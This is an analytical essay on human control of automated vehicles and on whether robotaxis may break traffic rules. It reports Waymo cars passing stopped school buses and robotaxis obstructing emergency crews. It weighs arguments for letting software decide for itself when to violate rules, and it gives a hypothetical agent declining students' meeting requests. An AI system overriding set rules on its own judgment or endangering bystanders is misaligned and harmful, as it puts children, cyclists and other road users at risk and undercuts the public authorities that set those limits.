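Distance on the scale depends partly on time. The intention to brake comes just before the braking, whereas a parliament may have passed the traffic law decades ago. Only their order matters, not the amount of time between them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give the example of a person on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars around a crater. The signal takes about 14 minutes to arrive, but the intention to steer is still at the proximal end of the scale.

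How distal a reason is also depends on its complexity. The plan to reach the office contains simpler intentions, such as taking a certain road, which in turn contain intentions to brake and turn. The intention to brake usually contains no simpler intention. A distal reason affects the vehicle only through more proximal ones, because a plan to reach the office has no effect until a driver or the automated system turns the wheel.

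Different people therefore influence the car at different levels, and its design affects how much influence each has. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) notes that a system may respond mainly to the distal reasons of people higher up the chain of design and operation, or mainly to the driver's proximal ones. In a robotaxi, even strategic decisions may be split between two parties. The passenger chooses the destination, but SAE International lists route selection among the fleet operator's functions.

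### A difference of degree, role or timing

On this scale, long-term guides seem to differ from immediate considerations only in degree. A traffic law may hold for decades, a speed limit at roadworks for weeks, a trip plan for an hour and a decision to overtake for a few seconds, with no obvious point at which the guides stop. This reading helps a designer who wants to list everything a car should respond to, but time and complexity do not always go together. A police officer's order to stop is simple and applies at once, yet it has the authority of law. Getting through a busy junction takes only seconds but involves many smaller decisions.

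Suryana had difficulty sorting the reasons that experts gave for how automated vehicles should behave. The resulting chart plots the level of each reason against whether it concerns the moment, the trip or the long term. Members of the research team also disagreed about the levels. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, one pair of coders reached 0.77 for moral reasons and another pair reached 0.62 for tactical ones. Agreement was no higher than 0.22 for strategic reasons and 0.18 for operational ones. Suryana attributes the disagreement to ambiguous answers and reasons that fitted more than one level. The operational figure may understate agreement, because experts gave few operational reasons and this measure can be low for rare categories even when coders mostly agree.

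A deeper problem is that the facts in the last column of the table have no place on the scale, since a fact such as an empty lane is not an intention, a plan or a norm. These facts seem to be reasons, while the guides are the grounds that make them count as reasons. The value of the cyclist's life makes it matter that she is drifting, and the passenger's plan makes it matter when the meeting starts. This explains how a guide can stay the same while new facts change what the car ought to do from second to second.

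However, long-term guides do not always last longer than immediate considerations. A dip that hides oncoming traffic is an immediate consideration, though it may stay in the road for centuries. A passenger who feels sick and asks for a gentle ride gives the car a guide that lasts for only one trip.

Long-term guides may instead differ from immediate considerations in timing, with people setting the guides before the trip and the car reading the facts during it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar idea for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Someone who had to approve every action would lose the benefit of delegating. The paper proposes that the person set a "normative agenda" in advance, containing the agent's purposes, its limits, the considerations it should respect and the conditions under which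 it must hand back control. Afterwards, the person inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

One example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students, whom the leader has committed to mentor. Nobody could see this from a single request. A robotaxi fleet could go wrong in the same way if each car had a good reason to take a short cut past a school, but together the cars made two thousand such trips a day, which nobody would have approved. The company would have to compare many trips to notice the problem, and then change a long-term guide.

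Long-term guides are usually set before a trip and immediate considerations usually arise during it, but this difference in timing is not strict. A car's map contains the position of a blind bend before the trip starts, and the applicable traffic code changes during the trip if the car crosses a border. Setting guides in advance is useful mainly because other people can examine them. A regulator can review a rule about passing distances before any car uses it, but cannot review in advance the particular gap that a car will find on a given trip.

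The difference in role matters most for justifying a manoeuvre. To tell whether a consideration supports overtaking, one has to know which facts it makes count for or against overtaking. Knowing that the consideration is distal, or that somebody entered it before the trip, is not enough.

### Changing the guide or the fact

A tester can use a simulator to check whether something works as a guide in a car's software. Changing a guide should change the car's behaviour in every similar scene, while changing a fact should change the behaviour only in the scene where that fact has changed. This check builds on the tracking condition of meaningful human control.

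Suppose the tester has 100 simulated scenes of a car behind a slow cyclist on a road with double yellow lines. In 60 of them, a vehicle is approaching or the road ahead is hidden. The tester deletes the rule against crossing the lines. If the car responds to both the rule and the danger, it should now overtake in most of the other 40 scenes and stay back in the 60. If it overtakes in all 100, the rule was the only thing that kept it from pulling out in front of other vehicles. If it overtakes in none, something else kept it in its lane, perhaps a pattern it learned from recordings of human drivers. The tester then restores the rule and moves the cyclist into a lay-by in one scene. The car should drive past her in that scene and behave as before in the other 99.

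The check works better for clear cases than for borderline ones. For example, when a road authority straightens a bend, it changes a fact, but the change affects every later trip there. The word "similar" also needs care, because deleting the rule makes no difference where another guide already keeps the car back.

*CARE-Drive* (2026) applies a related test to driving software built on models that process both images and language, checking whether the model's decisions respond in a systematic and interpretable way to reasons that people state explicitly. Such tests measure whether a guide influences decisions but not whether it should, since a car could respond to a bad guide with perfect consistency.

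### Mistakes at every level

Veluwenkamp, who argued that vehicles should track normative reasons, separates the distinction between distal and proximal reasons from the one between normative reasons and those that happen to move a driver. Although values and laws are at the distal end of the scale, Veluwenkamp argues that people can be mistaken at every level. Baum and colleagues also treat the two distinctions as independent.

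A passenger who doesn't know that their meeting has moved to the afternoon has a distal (long-term) motivating reason to hurry, but no normative reason to do so. Similarly, a manufacturer could have a policy of putting its customers' safety above everyone else's for decades, but the policy would never justify passing other road users more closely. A proximal (immediate) motivating reason may also rest on a factual mistake, as when a driver swerves around a shadow that looks like a pothole.

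Suryana's terminology can obscure this. The study defines all the reasons it collects as normative, but its classification calls only the top layer "normative reasons". A reader might conclude that the other layers concern driving technique rather than what the car ought to do. But the cyclist's drift towards the middle of the lane is a normative reason to give her more room, even though the car responds to it by steering.

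### Saving time at several levels

The same concern can appear at more than one level. One expert interviewed by Suryana and colleagues wanted automated vehicles to balance safety against efficiency over the whole trip. Another wanted the car to consider whether the passenger would like to get home sooner. The researchers classified both answers as strategic. A third expert warned that needless stopping and yielding disrupts traffic and frustrates other drivers, and the researchers classified this answer as tactical.

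In the cyclist case, people's freedom to get around is a value, arriving by nine is a trip plan, overtaking is a manoeuvre, and accelerating promptly is a matter of control. All four concern time, but they suggest different remedies for delay. Suppose the car could travel at 30 km/h, the cyclist rides at 15 km/h, and the no-passing stretch is 2 km long. Following her takes eight minutes instead of four. If a side road avoids the stretch but adds a kilometre, the car needs six minutes, so the detour recovers half the delay without bringing the car near the cyclist or the lines. Software that treats delay only as a reason to overtake would not search for another route.

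A designer can also count a concern too many times when it appears at several levels. If the design penalizes late arrival, low speed and time spent behind other road users, a four-minute delay behind a cyclist may count against the cyclist three times. But the passenger's lateness and the time lost by drivers queuing behind the car are separate losses. To avoid double counting, the designer has to identify who loses the time, because the level at which a concern appears does not determine who that is.

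### The 2016 Tesla crash

In 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, a level 2 system, hit a lorry crossing its path, killing the Tesla's driver. The car's sensors had failed to recognize the lorry. According to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, Tesla argued that the car had behaved in line with its limited capabilities and that the driver had failed to monitor it despite several warnings.

The car was highly responsive to the driver's proximal intentions, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also had a standing aim to arrive safely, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that the car was not designed to detect a conflict between this aim and his intention to leave the driving to the car, which he had shown by not touching the controls for a long time. Before it failed to detect the lorry, the car had failed to detect that the driver was in no position to intervene. If it had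 detected this, it could have slowed down gradually and stopped in the emergency lane. This kind of response does not require a fully self-driving car. SAE International noted in 2021 that some level 2 cars may brake to a full stop when the driver stops showing signs of supervising.

One can object that this analysis attributes the conflict to the driver only after the crash. The same movement of a car can fit many nested intentions, which Donald Davidson called the accordion effect. A driver who steers right may be leaving the motorway, going home, getting an early night and trying to do well at work. After a crash, an analyst can always widen the description to include an aim that the crash defeated. Since hardly anyone intends to crash, nearly every crash would then count as the car failing to respond to a distal reason, even if a tree had fallen on it without warning. The driver of the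 Tesla may also have felt no conflict. If he falsely believed that the car would detect any lorry in its way, he could leave the driving to it and still intend to arrive safely, so his mistake would have been about the car's abilities rather than a conflict between two intentions.

The objection works well against the claim about the driver's intentions, but less well against the criticism of the design. An engineer could know before any crash that drivers want to arrive alive. The car's unanswered warnings were also a fact available before the crash. They were a reason to slow down whatever the driver believed or intended, and would have been one even if no lorry had come. When a tree falls without warning, there is no such earlier fact, so not every crash reveals the same fault. The criticism can be stated in terms of normative reasons without guessing what the driver was thinking.

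### When a guide should resist the facts of the moment

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate their scale with a simple algorithm, in which the car responds to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. Lucy's car swerves around the wreck in the fog because her steering conflicts with her plan to get home safely. They present the algorithm as one possible policy that favours safety and public rules, and accept that another might give individual drivers more freedom.

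Taken literally, the algorithm gives the wrong answer when the cyclist swerves in front of the car. The intention to brake conflicts with the passenger's more distal plan to be on time, so the algorithm rules out braking. A defender can reply that the value of life is more distal still and defeats the passenger's plan, but the algorithm would then have to specify that a defeated reason cannot block others. The reply also works only because life matters more than punctuality, and distance on the scale does not measure importance. A passenger's plan to retire early is more distal than a wish not to frighten the cyclist, but it is not more important. Two conflicting values, such as safety and freedom of movement, may also be equally distant from the behaviour.

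Bratman's account of plans gives a better idea of when a guide should hold. He writes that distal intentions "resist (to some extent) revision and reconsideration". People have limited time to deliberate, and they need to be able to rely on their own decisions and on one another's. They couldn't use plans to coordinate if they reconsidered them at every new fact, but it would be dangerous if they could never reconsider them.

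Only part of this applies to a car. People save effort by not reconsidering their decisions, but a planner that compares trajectories ten times a second has much less need to. Other people still have to coordinate with the car, though. Suppose a car travelling at 30 km/h may lawfully pass a cyclist travelling at 15 km/h, and has to gain 25 metres on her to do so. Passing takes six seconds, during which the planner could reverse its decision 60 times. If passing and following score almost the same, small measurement errors could make the car pull out, drop back and pull out again. Neither the cyclist nor the driver behind could tell what it was going to do. The planner should therefore keep to its decision to pass when the scores change slightly, but abandon it if an oncoming van appears, because the decision depended on the lane staying clear.

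The same reasoning applies to longer-lasting guides. A guide should usually stand despite facts that the people who adopted it had already allowed for, but it should be open to revision when a fact shows that one of its assumptions is false or that following it would defeat its purpose. A message that the meeting has moved undermines the plan to arrive by nine, but a red light does not, because any sensible plan allows for red lights. Likewise, an empty lane does not undermine the yellow lines, because the authority that painted them knew that the lane would often be empty. It may not have allowed for a cyclist lying in front of the car. The lines also raise a question of authority, because the passenger may abandon a private plan but did not make the traffic rule.

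Nobody can list in advance every fact that should defeat a guide, so Baum and colleagues treat guides as defaults that hold until such a fact comes up. The research leader's agent may normally decline requests from journalists, but not when the journalist is an old collaborator. When the agent is uncertain, the situation is new, or the stakes are high, the agenda can require the agent to ask a person. A car following the cyclist at a safe distance could do this, because it can keep following her while it waits for an answer. If she falls in front of it, there is no time to ask, so the designers must have decided beforehand which guides the car should set aside.

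## Whether a vehicle may break a traffic rule for a good reason

If a cyclist falls in front of a car and the opposite lane is clear, almost everyone thinks the car should cross the yellow lines rather than hit her. The duty of care and the defence of necessity already allow for such emergencies. People disagree more about lesser reasons for breaking a rule, such as avoiding delay or discomfort, or slightly reducing risk. A car behind a slow cyclist has only these lesser reasons to cross the lines. When Suryana and colleagues interviewed experts about this case, the experts disagreed about what the car would do, and some also said what it should do.

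### What the experts wanted cars to consider

Suryana invited 35 experts, and 18 took part. Twelve were from universities and six from industry. Seven worked in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in the United Kingdom and one in Israel. Their fields included motion planning, safety, psychology, ethics and law. The interviewer first asked what an automated vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre, which moral aspects it should take into account, and how these would affect the manoeuvre.

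The researchers divided the answers into statements and separated the behaviour each expert recommended from the reason for it. If an expert wanted cars to slow down near pedestrians to protect them, slowing down was the behaviour and the pedestrians' safety was the reason. Where an expert left the reason unstated, the researchers inferred it from context. They also recorded whose reason it was and assigned it to one or more levels of the proximity scale. Finally, they grouped similar reasons into thirteen categories, all of which had appeared by the fourteenth interview. The levels in this table are those at which experts described a matching behaviour:

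| Category | Example from the interviews | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Leave extra room where the view is blocked | All four |
| Rule compliance | Obey signals and signs | Values and laws, tactical, operational |
| Fairness | Protect people equally, whatever their wealth | Values and laws, strategic, tactical |
| Interaction management | Slow down visibly to let a pedestrian cross | Values and laws, strategic, tactical |
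| Cultural adaptation | Yield as local people expect | Values and laws, strategic, tactical |
| Social appropriateness | Avoid movements that feel threatening | Values and laws, tactical |
| Environmental impact | Drive smoothly to reduce emissions | Values and laws, strategic |
| Efficiency | Avoid hesitation that disrupts traffic | Strategic, tactical |
| Acceptance | Drive in a way that passengers find acceptable | Strategic, tactical |
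| Comfort | Avoid harsh braking | Strategic, tactical |
| Continuous control | Keep monitoring the surroundings | Operational |
| Control transition | Warn the driver in good time before a handover | Operational |
| Vigilance and readiness | Do not depend on the driver staying alert | Operational |

Experts already disagreed at this stage about following traffic rules. One wanted cars to follow the rules even when moral guidance is unclear, because rules remain a stable reference. Another thought that matching the speed of traffic could be safer than keeping strictly to the limit, but still wanted cars to obey the law at roundabouts where local drivers do not.

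### What they said about the cyclist

The interviewer then showed a video of the car behind the cyclist and asked what everyone in the scene would do next, and why. None of these questions asked what the car *should* do, but some experts volunteered a view. Suryana counted how often experts mentioned each kind of reason:

| Reason | Car will follow | Car will overtake | Car should follow | Car should overtake |
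|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Rule compliance | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Efficiency | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Interaction management | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Comfort | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Control transition and all others | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

These are counts of mentions, and one expert could mention several reasons. Only one expert said that the car should stay behind the cyclist. That expert, a Dutch researcher, was the only participant who studied the legal aspects of automated vehicles. Suryana names six who said that the car should overtake, so most of the 18 experts have no recorded position.

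Most of the predictions that the car would overtake involved a human taking control. Five experts expected the driver to take the wheel and pass the cyclist, often to avoid being late, in which case the driver, rather than the software, would be breaking the rule.

The numbers for rule compliance are also easy to misread. One expert who cited compliance as a reason to overtake had in mind Britain's exception for slow cyclists, which would make overtaking legal. The three mentions under "should overtake" came from experts who acknowledged that crossing the lines might be illegal but thought other considerations mattered more.

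Those who favoured overtaking said that a car following for a long time could stress the cyclist, frustrate its passengers and the drivers behind, and disrupt traffic. One added that smoother traffic lowers emissions. Experts on both sides appealed to safety, since staying behind avoids a risky manoeuvre and overtaking avoids the risks of a disrupted queue.

The interviewer also asked the experts to rank the intentions of three people. The passenger wants to pass the cyclist and arrive on time, the cyclist wants the car to keep a safe distance, and the policymaker wants both to stay in their lanes for everyone's safety. Twelve experts ranked the cyclist's intention first, five ranked the policymaker's first, and none ranked the passenger's first. One refused to rank them, arguing that legal and safety obligations should settle the matter instead of preferences.

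Since nobody put the passenger first or the cyclist last, only three complete rankings are possible, and the published totals determine how many experts chose each:

| Ranking | Experts |
|---|---|
| Cyclist, passenger, policymaker | 7 |
| Cyclist, policymaker, passenger | 5 |
| Policymaker, cyclist, passenger | 5 |

### The resulting order of priorities

Suryana derives three guidelines from the interviews. Cars must always put the safety of the most vulnerable road users ahead of the interests of better protected people, including passengers. They should obey the law by default, but may deviate from it when strict obedience would endanger vulnerable people or harm collective interests, as long as they can fully maintain safety. Any deviation should serve the public good, not only the occupants' convenience.

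The experts most strongly supported the first guideline, but it does not require the car to overtake, because the car can also give the cyclist the distance she wants by dropping back. The law's place in the order is less certain. Ten experts ranked the policymaker above the passenger and seven did the reverse, so a few different participants could have changed the result. The order also depends on how the researchers interpreted the experts' explanations. In the 2025 version of the study, Suryana and colleagues relied on those explanations alone and did not report the ranking task.

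It is also unclear how far expert opinion can show that a violation is justified. An experienced designer of motion planners knows a great deal about how cars behave, but is not thereby an authority on how much risk a cyclist should bear for other people's benefit. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and referrals, so the participants may think alike. The experts' arguments for overtaking could still be good, but their quality does not depend on how many experts made them.

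The guidelines need more detail before a programmer could use them. Taken literally, the requirement to maintain safety fully would forbid almost every crossing, because even a lane that looks empty involves some risk. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Under the public-good requirement, the passenger's meeting is not a sufficient reason to break a rule, but five drivers waiting behind the car may have meetings too. If their delay counts as a collective interest, convenience can justify a violation as long as enough people share it.

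### Arguments for justified violations

Traffic rules exist largely to keep people safe, but a rule can fail to do this in a situation its drafters did not foresee. In its 2020 recommendation on non-compliance, the European Commission's expert group treated traffic rules as a means to road safety rather than an end in themselves, and accepted that safety may sometimes require a vehicle to break one. The group called for policymakers and researchers to consider revising the rules and to investigate which exceptions would be acceptable. This reasoning supports crossing the lines on the road to avoid a fallen cyclist much more clearly than crossing them to save time. A defender of strict compliance can reply that the group asked for research into exceptions and did not invite manufacturers to invent their own.

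Careful drivers sometimes break traffic rules, for example by crossing a lane line to avoid a branch or edging past a red light to let an ambulance through, and few people would criticize them. A car that refuses to do the same is worse than a careful driver in those situations, even if it is better in most others. But drivers who break rules carelessly usually think they are being sensible too. Someone who overtakes before a blind bend may think it is safe because they have done it a hundred times without meeting an oncoming car. What drivers do therefore shows that some exceptions are reasonable, but not that drivers can reliably tell which ones.

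Obeying a traffic rule can also create danger. A driver travelling at 30 km/h needs six seconds to gain the 25 metres required to pass a cyclist riding at 15 km/h. If a rule keeps an autonomous car behind the cyclist, an impatient driver behind the car has to pass both and gain perhaps 40 metres. At the same speed, this takes 9.6 seconds, so the driver spends 60% longer on the wrong side of the road.

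The autonomous car can often remove this danger lawfully by pulling into a lay-by and letting the queue pass. Where there is no lay-by, the remaining danger comes from another driver's decision to overtake illegally. If such decisions justified crossing the lines, the protection the lines gave everyone else would depend on the most impatient drivers.

### Arguments against them

As with passing distances, a small risk adds up across a fleet. Suppose that 3,000 cars each pass two slow cyclists a day where overtaking is illegal. The fleet then crosses the center line about 2.2 million times a year. If one crossing in a million ends in a head-on collision, the policy causes about two such collisions a year. Human drivers might cause more, but their mistakes vary, whereas a software fault can affect every car at once. Supporters of justified violations reply that the benefits of a good exception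 also add up across a fleet. They add that a company can correct a fault in every car within days, which is true only if the correction works.

Other people also rely on cars to follow the rules. Oncoming drivers rely on them not to cross double lines, and children getting off a school bus rely on them to stop. Supporters of exceptions can argue that breaking a rule lets nobody down when nobody is there. But the car must first establish that nobody is there, and road authorities paint double lines where this is difficult.

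Companies have an interest in finding exceptions, because a robotaxi that finishes its trip sooner can pick up another paying passenger, while the cyclist and any oncoming driver bear the added risk. Suryana's third guideline offers only limited protection, because an operator can usually point to other drivers who also benefited. Supporters of exceptions would have a better answer if they proposed that a public authority define the acceptable ones, which it could do while requiring the operator to report every use.

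If a rule works badly, the authority can also change it. Britain's exception for slow cyclists lets a driver pass them without breaking the law, and the public can see what the exception permits. Supporters of justified violations reply that legislation is too slow to deal with obstacles such as a newly fallen branch. This reply is convincing for rare emergencies but much weaker for slow cyclists, because a large fleet may meet them every day and its operator could give the authority plenty of evidence about them.

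### Waymo's cars and school buses

The most thoroughly documented violations by robotaxis involve American school buses. When a bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm. Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped. In autumn 2025, several Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove past it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

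Waymo explained the cause in a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its software to keep cars from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could drive on because it calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying still for a school bus took precedence over keeping out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

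A vehicle may break a traffic rule for a good reason only if the reason is based on fact, it is of a kind that can justify breaking that rule, and there is no adequate lawful alternative. The car drove past the bus to avoid holding it up, which often matters, but the software was wrong about both the facts and their importance. A bus that is loading children is not trying to move, so a car waiting for it does not delay it. Even if the car had been delaying the bus, this would not have justified driving past while a child might be crossing.

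Another violation, on 12 January 2026, involved a different mistake. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, reports that an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. As a cautious design might require, the car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms without anyone having weighed the rule against anything else.

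Five other vehicles also passed the bus, one of them following the Waymo. What drivers commonly do can therefore be a poor guide to which violations are sensible. A robotaxi that breaks a rule may also encourage the driver behind it to do the same, though the follower here might have passed the bus anyway.

Waymo believed its November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Austin's school district nevertheless reported five more incidents that month and wanted the company to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents reported during its first investigation happened after Waymo finished the update. The second inquiry was still open in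 the second half of that month.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that 2,895 cars are under review, and that the Austin district documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta documented six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then continued while a student was crossing the street. The incidents do not all have the same cause, and investigators have yet to explain the later ones. Even so, the incidents cast doubt on the argument that a company can easily correct a fault across its fleet.

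### Cars in the way of emergency crews

Robotaxis that block ambulances may be failing to handle emergency scenes rather than obeying traffic rules too strictly. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency crews. Some vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had failed to recognize or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. The agency called the problem a "functional insufficiency" (quoted in Holland & Knight, 2026).

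A car can block an ambulance because it will not cross a solid line to make room, because it has not recognized the ambulance, or because it cannot find a path and stops. Only the first is a case of excessive obedience. Excessive obedience also does not explain why a car drives into a fire scene, and permission to break rules would not help it recognize a flare. Nor does it explain why Waymo cars drove through construction zones at speed, a problem that led Waymo to recall thousands of vehicles and suspend its motorway service (Transport Topics, 2026).

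States have responded by putting pressure on operators. Texas will require licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). California will penalize companies whose vehicles block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026). This penalty gives a company a strong reason to move its car, but does not by itself settle whether the car may cross a solid line or mount a kerb to get out of the way.

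### Three policies

A regulator could forbid cars ever to break an explicit traffic rule, permit violations only under conditions listed in advance, or let the software judge each case as it arises. The policies would have these effects:

| Situation | Never | Only as listed | Judgement at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow cyclist, opposite lane looks empty | Stay behind | Stay behind, unless the list covers slow cyclists | Pass if the benefits seem to outweigh the risk |
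| Cyclist falls in front of the car | Brake in lane, even if the car will hit her | Cross the lines if the list covers imminent collisions and the lane is clear | Cross if this seems safest |
| Ambulance needs room at a red light | Stay behind the stop line | Edge forward if the list covers this | Edge forward if it seems safe |
| Car wrongly calculates that it is delaying a school bus | Stay still | Stay still | May drive past the bus |
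| Car or remote assistant fails to recognize the bus's signals | May drive past | May drive past | May drive past |

The first policy is the easiest to enforce, but it leads to an unacceptable result when the cyclist falls. Its defenders can avoid this by counting necessity as part of the law, but in practice their position then becomes the second policy with a very short list. Judgement at the time handles unforeseen situations best, but it also means that any error about facts or priorities can lead to a violation, as in the first group of school bus cases. None of the policies helps when the car does not know that a rule applies.

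A list of exceptions can set general conditions rather than describe every possible scene, as D'Amato and colleagues' exception for imminent collisions does. The software still has to judge whether these conditions hold, but it cannot add a new reason for breaking a rule, such as the length of the queue behind the car. This arrangement seems right at present, because the cars have misjudged quite simple situations, and a public list keeps companies from deciding for themselves which of their customers' interests justify a risk to others.

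*Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026), an opinion piece for Streetsblog, makes a similar proposal. Manufacturers would identify situations in which ordinary rules may conflict with emergency directions, temporary road conditions or people's safety, and demonstrate what the car does in each. Remote assistants would have defined powers, and regulators would know how the company logs their decisions and how quickly it can withdraw their authority. The United States has an opportunity to adopt such tests, because NHTSA announced in July 2026 that it was accelerating work on the first American performance standards for automated vehicles (*Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*).

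The car needs a safe default for situations outside the list. German law requires it to stop safely and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor. The January incident in Austin shows that this safeguard depends on the supervisor answering correctly. A car might therefore need a second confirmation before it acts on an answer that its own cameras contradict.

### Data that would help to choose

Counts of violations are hard to interpret without knowing how often cars could have committed one. Nineteen violations in Austin would be a poor record over a thousand encounters with stopped buses and a much better one over a million. A school district could test Waymo's belief that its cars do better than people by comparing the two on the same streets at the same times of day, since the cameras on the buses' stop arms record both human drivers and robotaxis.

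Operators could test the software's judgement without letting it break any rules. While a car stays behind a cyclist, the software would record each moment at which it would have crossed the lines. The operator would then check whether an oncoming vehicle appeared before the car could have returned to its lane. If the software makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, the highest error rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is about:

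3 / n

An operator would need about three million trials without an error to show that fewer than one crossing in a million would have been a mistake. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each meet two such cyclists a day would take 500 days to complete those trials. The result would apply only to roads like those in the test, and a major software update might require a new test.

Regulators would also need to know how much harm cars cause by obeying traffic rules. For each long delay or blocked ambulance, an operator could report which rule kept the car from moving, whether there was a lawful way out, and what the people nearby did. Crash figures alone would leave out near misses, such as a driver who narrowly gets past both the stopped car and a cyclist. If obedience hardly ever caused harm, there would be little reason to permit violations outside emergencies. If the harm came mostly from a few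 recurring situations, such as ambulances at red lights, the authority could add those to the list of exceptions. The case for letting the software judge each situation as it arose would be strong only if much of the harm came from situations too varied to list, and the software had also passed a test of the crossings it chose but did not carry out.

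## How values and rules are turned into a choice between manoeuvres

Many reasons can bear on how a car should behave behind a cyclist, but its planner must choose one trajectory. Engineers have several methods for making this choice, which differ mainly in whether they allow reasons to be traded against each other. Saving enough time can make up for a small breach of traffic law only if the method allows such trade-offs.

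With a weighted sum, a gain in any respect can make up for a loss in another. Under a strict ranking of rules, no gain on a lower rule can make up for a violation of a higher one. Minimum thresholds allow gains to offset losses only among manoeuvres that are good enough in every respect. Structured argument has no quantities to trade, because the principles behind the norms determine which norm defeats another.

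An invented example shows how much the choice of manoeuvre depends on the method. Suppose developers score three manoeuvres from 0 to 1 for how well each fits the law, the cyclist's interests and the passenger's. Following the cyclist is legal, but it keeps a car behind her and makes the passenger late. A wide pass gives her plenty of room but takes the car far over the double yellow lines. A close pass takes the car less far over the lines but gives her too little room.

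| Manoeuvre | Law | Cyclist | Passenger | Sum with equal weights | Sum with law counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Overtake wide | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Overtake close | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

### Weighted sums

With equal weights, the car takes the wide pass. If the law's score has twice the weight of each other score, the car follows instead. The choice changes when the law's weight passes about 1.67 times that of each other score, even though the scene on the road stays the same.

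Weighted sums nearly always produce an answer, and they let a large benefit outweigh a trivial drawback. If touching the line with one wheel would give the cyclist an extra metre, it is hard to believe that the touch should rule out the manoeuvre. People can also infer something about the weights from the car's choice. If the car takes the wide pass, someone who knows the scores and assumes that the two people count equally can work out that the law had less than 1.67 times the weight of either person. Suryana and colleagues suggest that regulators could examine a car this way without access to its source code.

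Changing a weight can have unexpected effects, though. Suppose the passenger counts three times as much as the cyclist, and the law counts the same as the cyclist. The car then takes the wide pass. If a developer triples the law's weight to make the car more law-abiding, the car takes the close pass instead, which scores 5.1 against 4.8 for the wide pass and 4.4 for following. The car crosses the lines less but leaves the cyclist less room.

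The sums also depend on how many people the developers count. With the law counted twice and one passenger on board, the car follows. With a second passenger who has the same scores as the first, overtaking scores higher, by 3.5 to 3.1. Some readers may find it absurd that a car may cross the lines with two passengers but not with one. Because the arithmetic is correct, they would have to reject the assumption that avoiding delay can make up for crossing the lines.

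### Ranking the rules

A strict ranking does not make that assumption. The planner compares the manoeuvres on the highest-ranked score and uses the next one only to break a tie. If the law ranks first, the car follows the cyclist, however many passengers it carries. If the cyclist ranks first, the car takes the wide pass. If the passenger ranks first, the two passes tie at 0.9 and the second-ranked score decides between them.

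A very large weight does not fully reproduce a ranking. Suppose a fourth trajectory clips the line by a few centimetres and scores 0.99 for the law and 0.9 for each person. It beats following unless the law has more than 100 times the weight of each other score, and a smaller breach would require an even larger weight. Weights can reproduce a ranking if each rule is simply either broken or not. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) grades whole drives this way, giving each rule a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules below it. Four rules in strict order get the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule counts for more than breaking all the others together.

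*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes a ranking method used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that measures how badly a possible outcome violates a requirement, with zero for full compliance. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the function could be the time the car spends above 45 km/h. If the car has to exceed the limit for the sake of a higher-ranked rule, it will then do so as briefly as possible. The method has no category of forbidden outcomes, so if every option is terrible, the car takes the least terrible one.

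The ranking of the rules determines the ranking of the outcomes. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. The ranking of the rules may be partial, meaning that for some pairs of rules, neither is ranked relative to the other.

Suppose the law and the cyclist's interests both rank above the passenger's, but neither ranks above the other. The close pass is ruled out because it is worse than following for both the law and the cyclist, and the passenger's gain cannot outweigh that. Following and the wide pass remain, and the rulebook does not rank one above the other. Censi and colleagues count this as an advantage because it leaves developers free to choose where the specification does not determine an answer. But they think priorities concerning safety and liability should come from national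 or global regulation after an informed public debate, rather than from engineers.

Developers can refine a partial rulebook by ordering two unordered rules, by adding a new rule at the bottom, or by merging rules of equal rank, for example with a weighted sum. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these steps reverses a preference that the rulebook already contained. The method therefore allows trade-offs, but only among rules that somebody has declared equally important.

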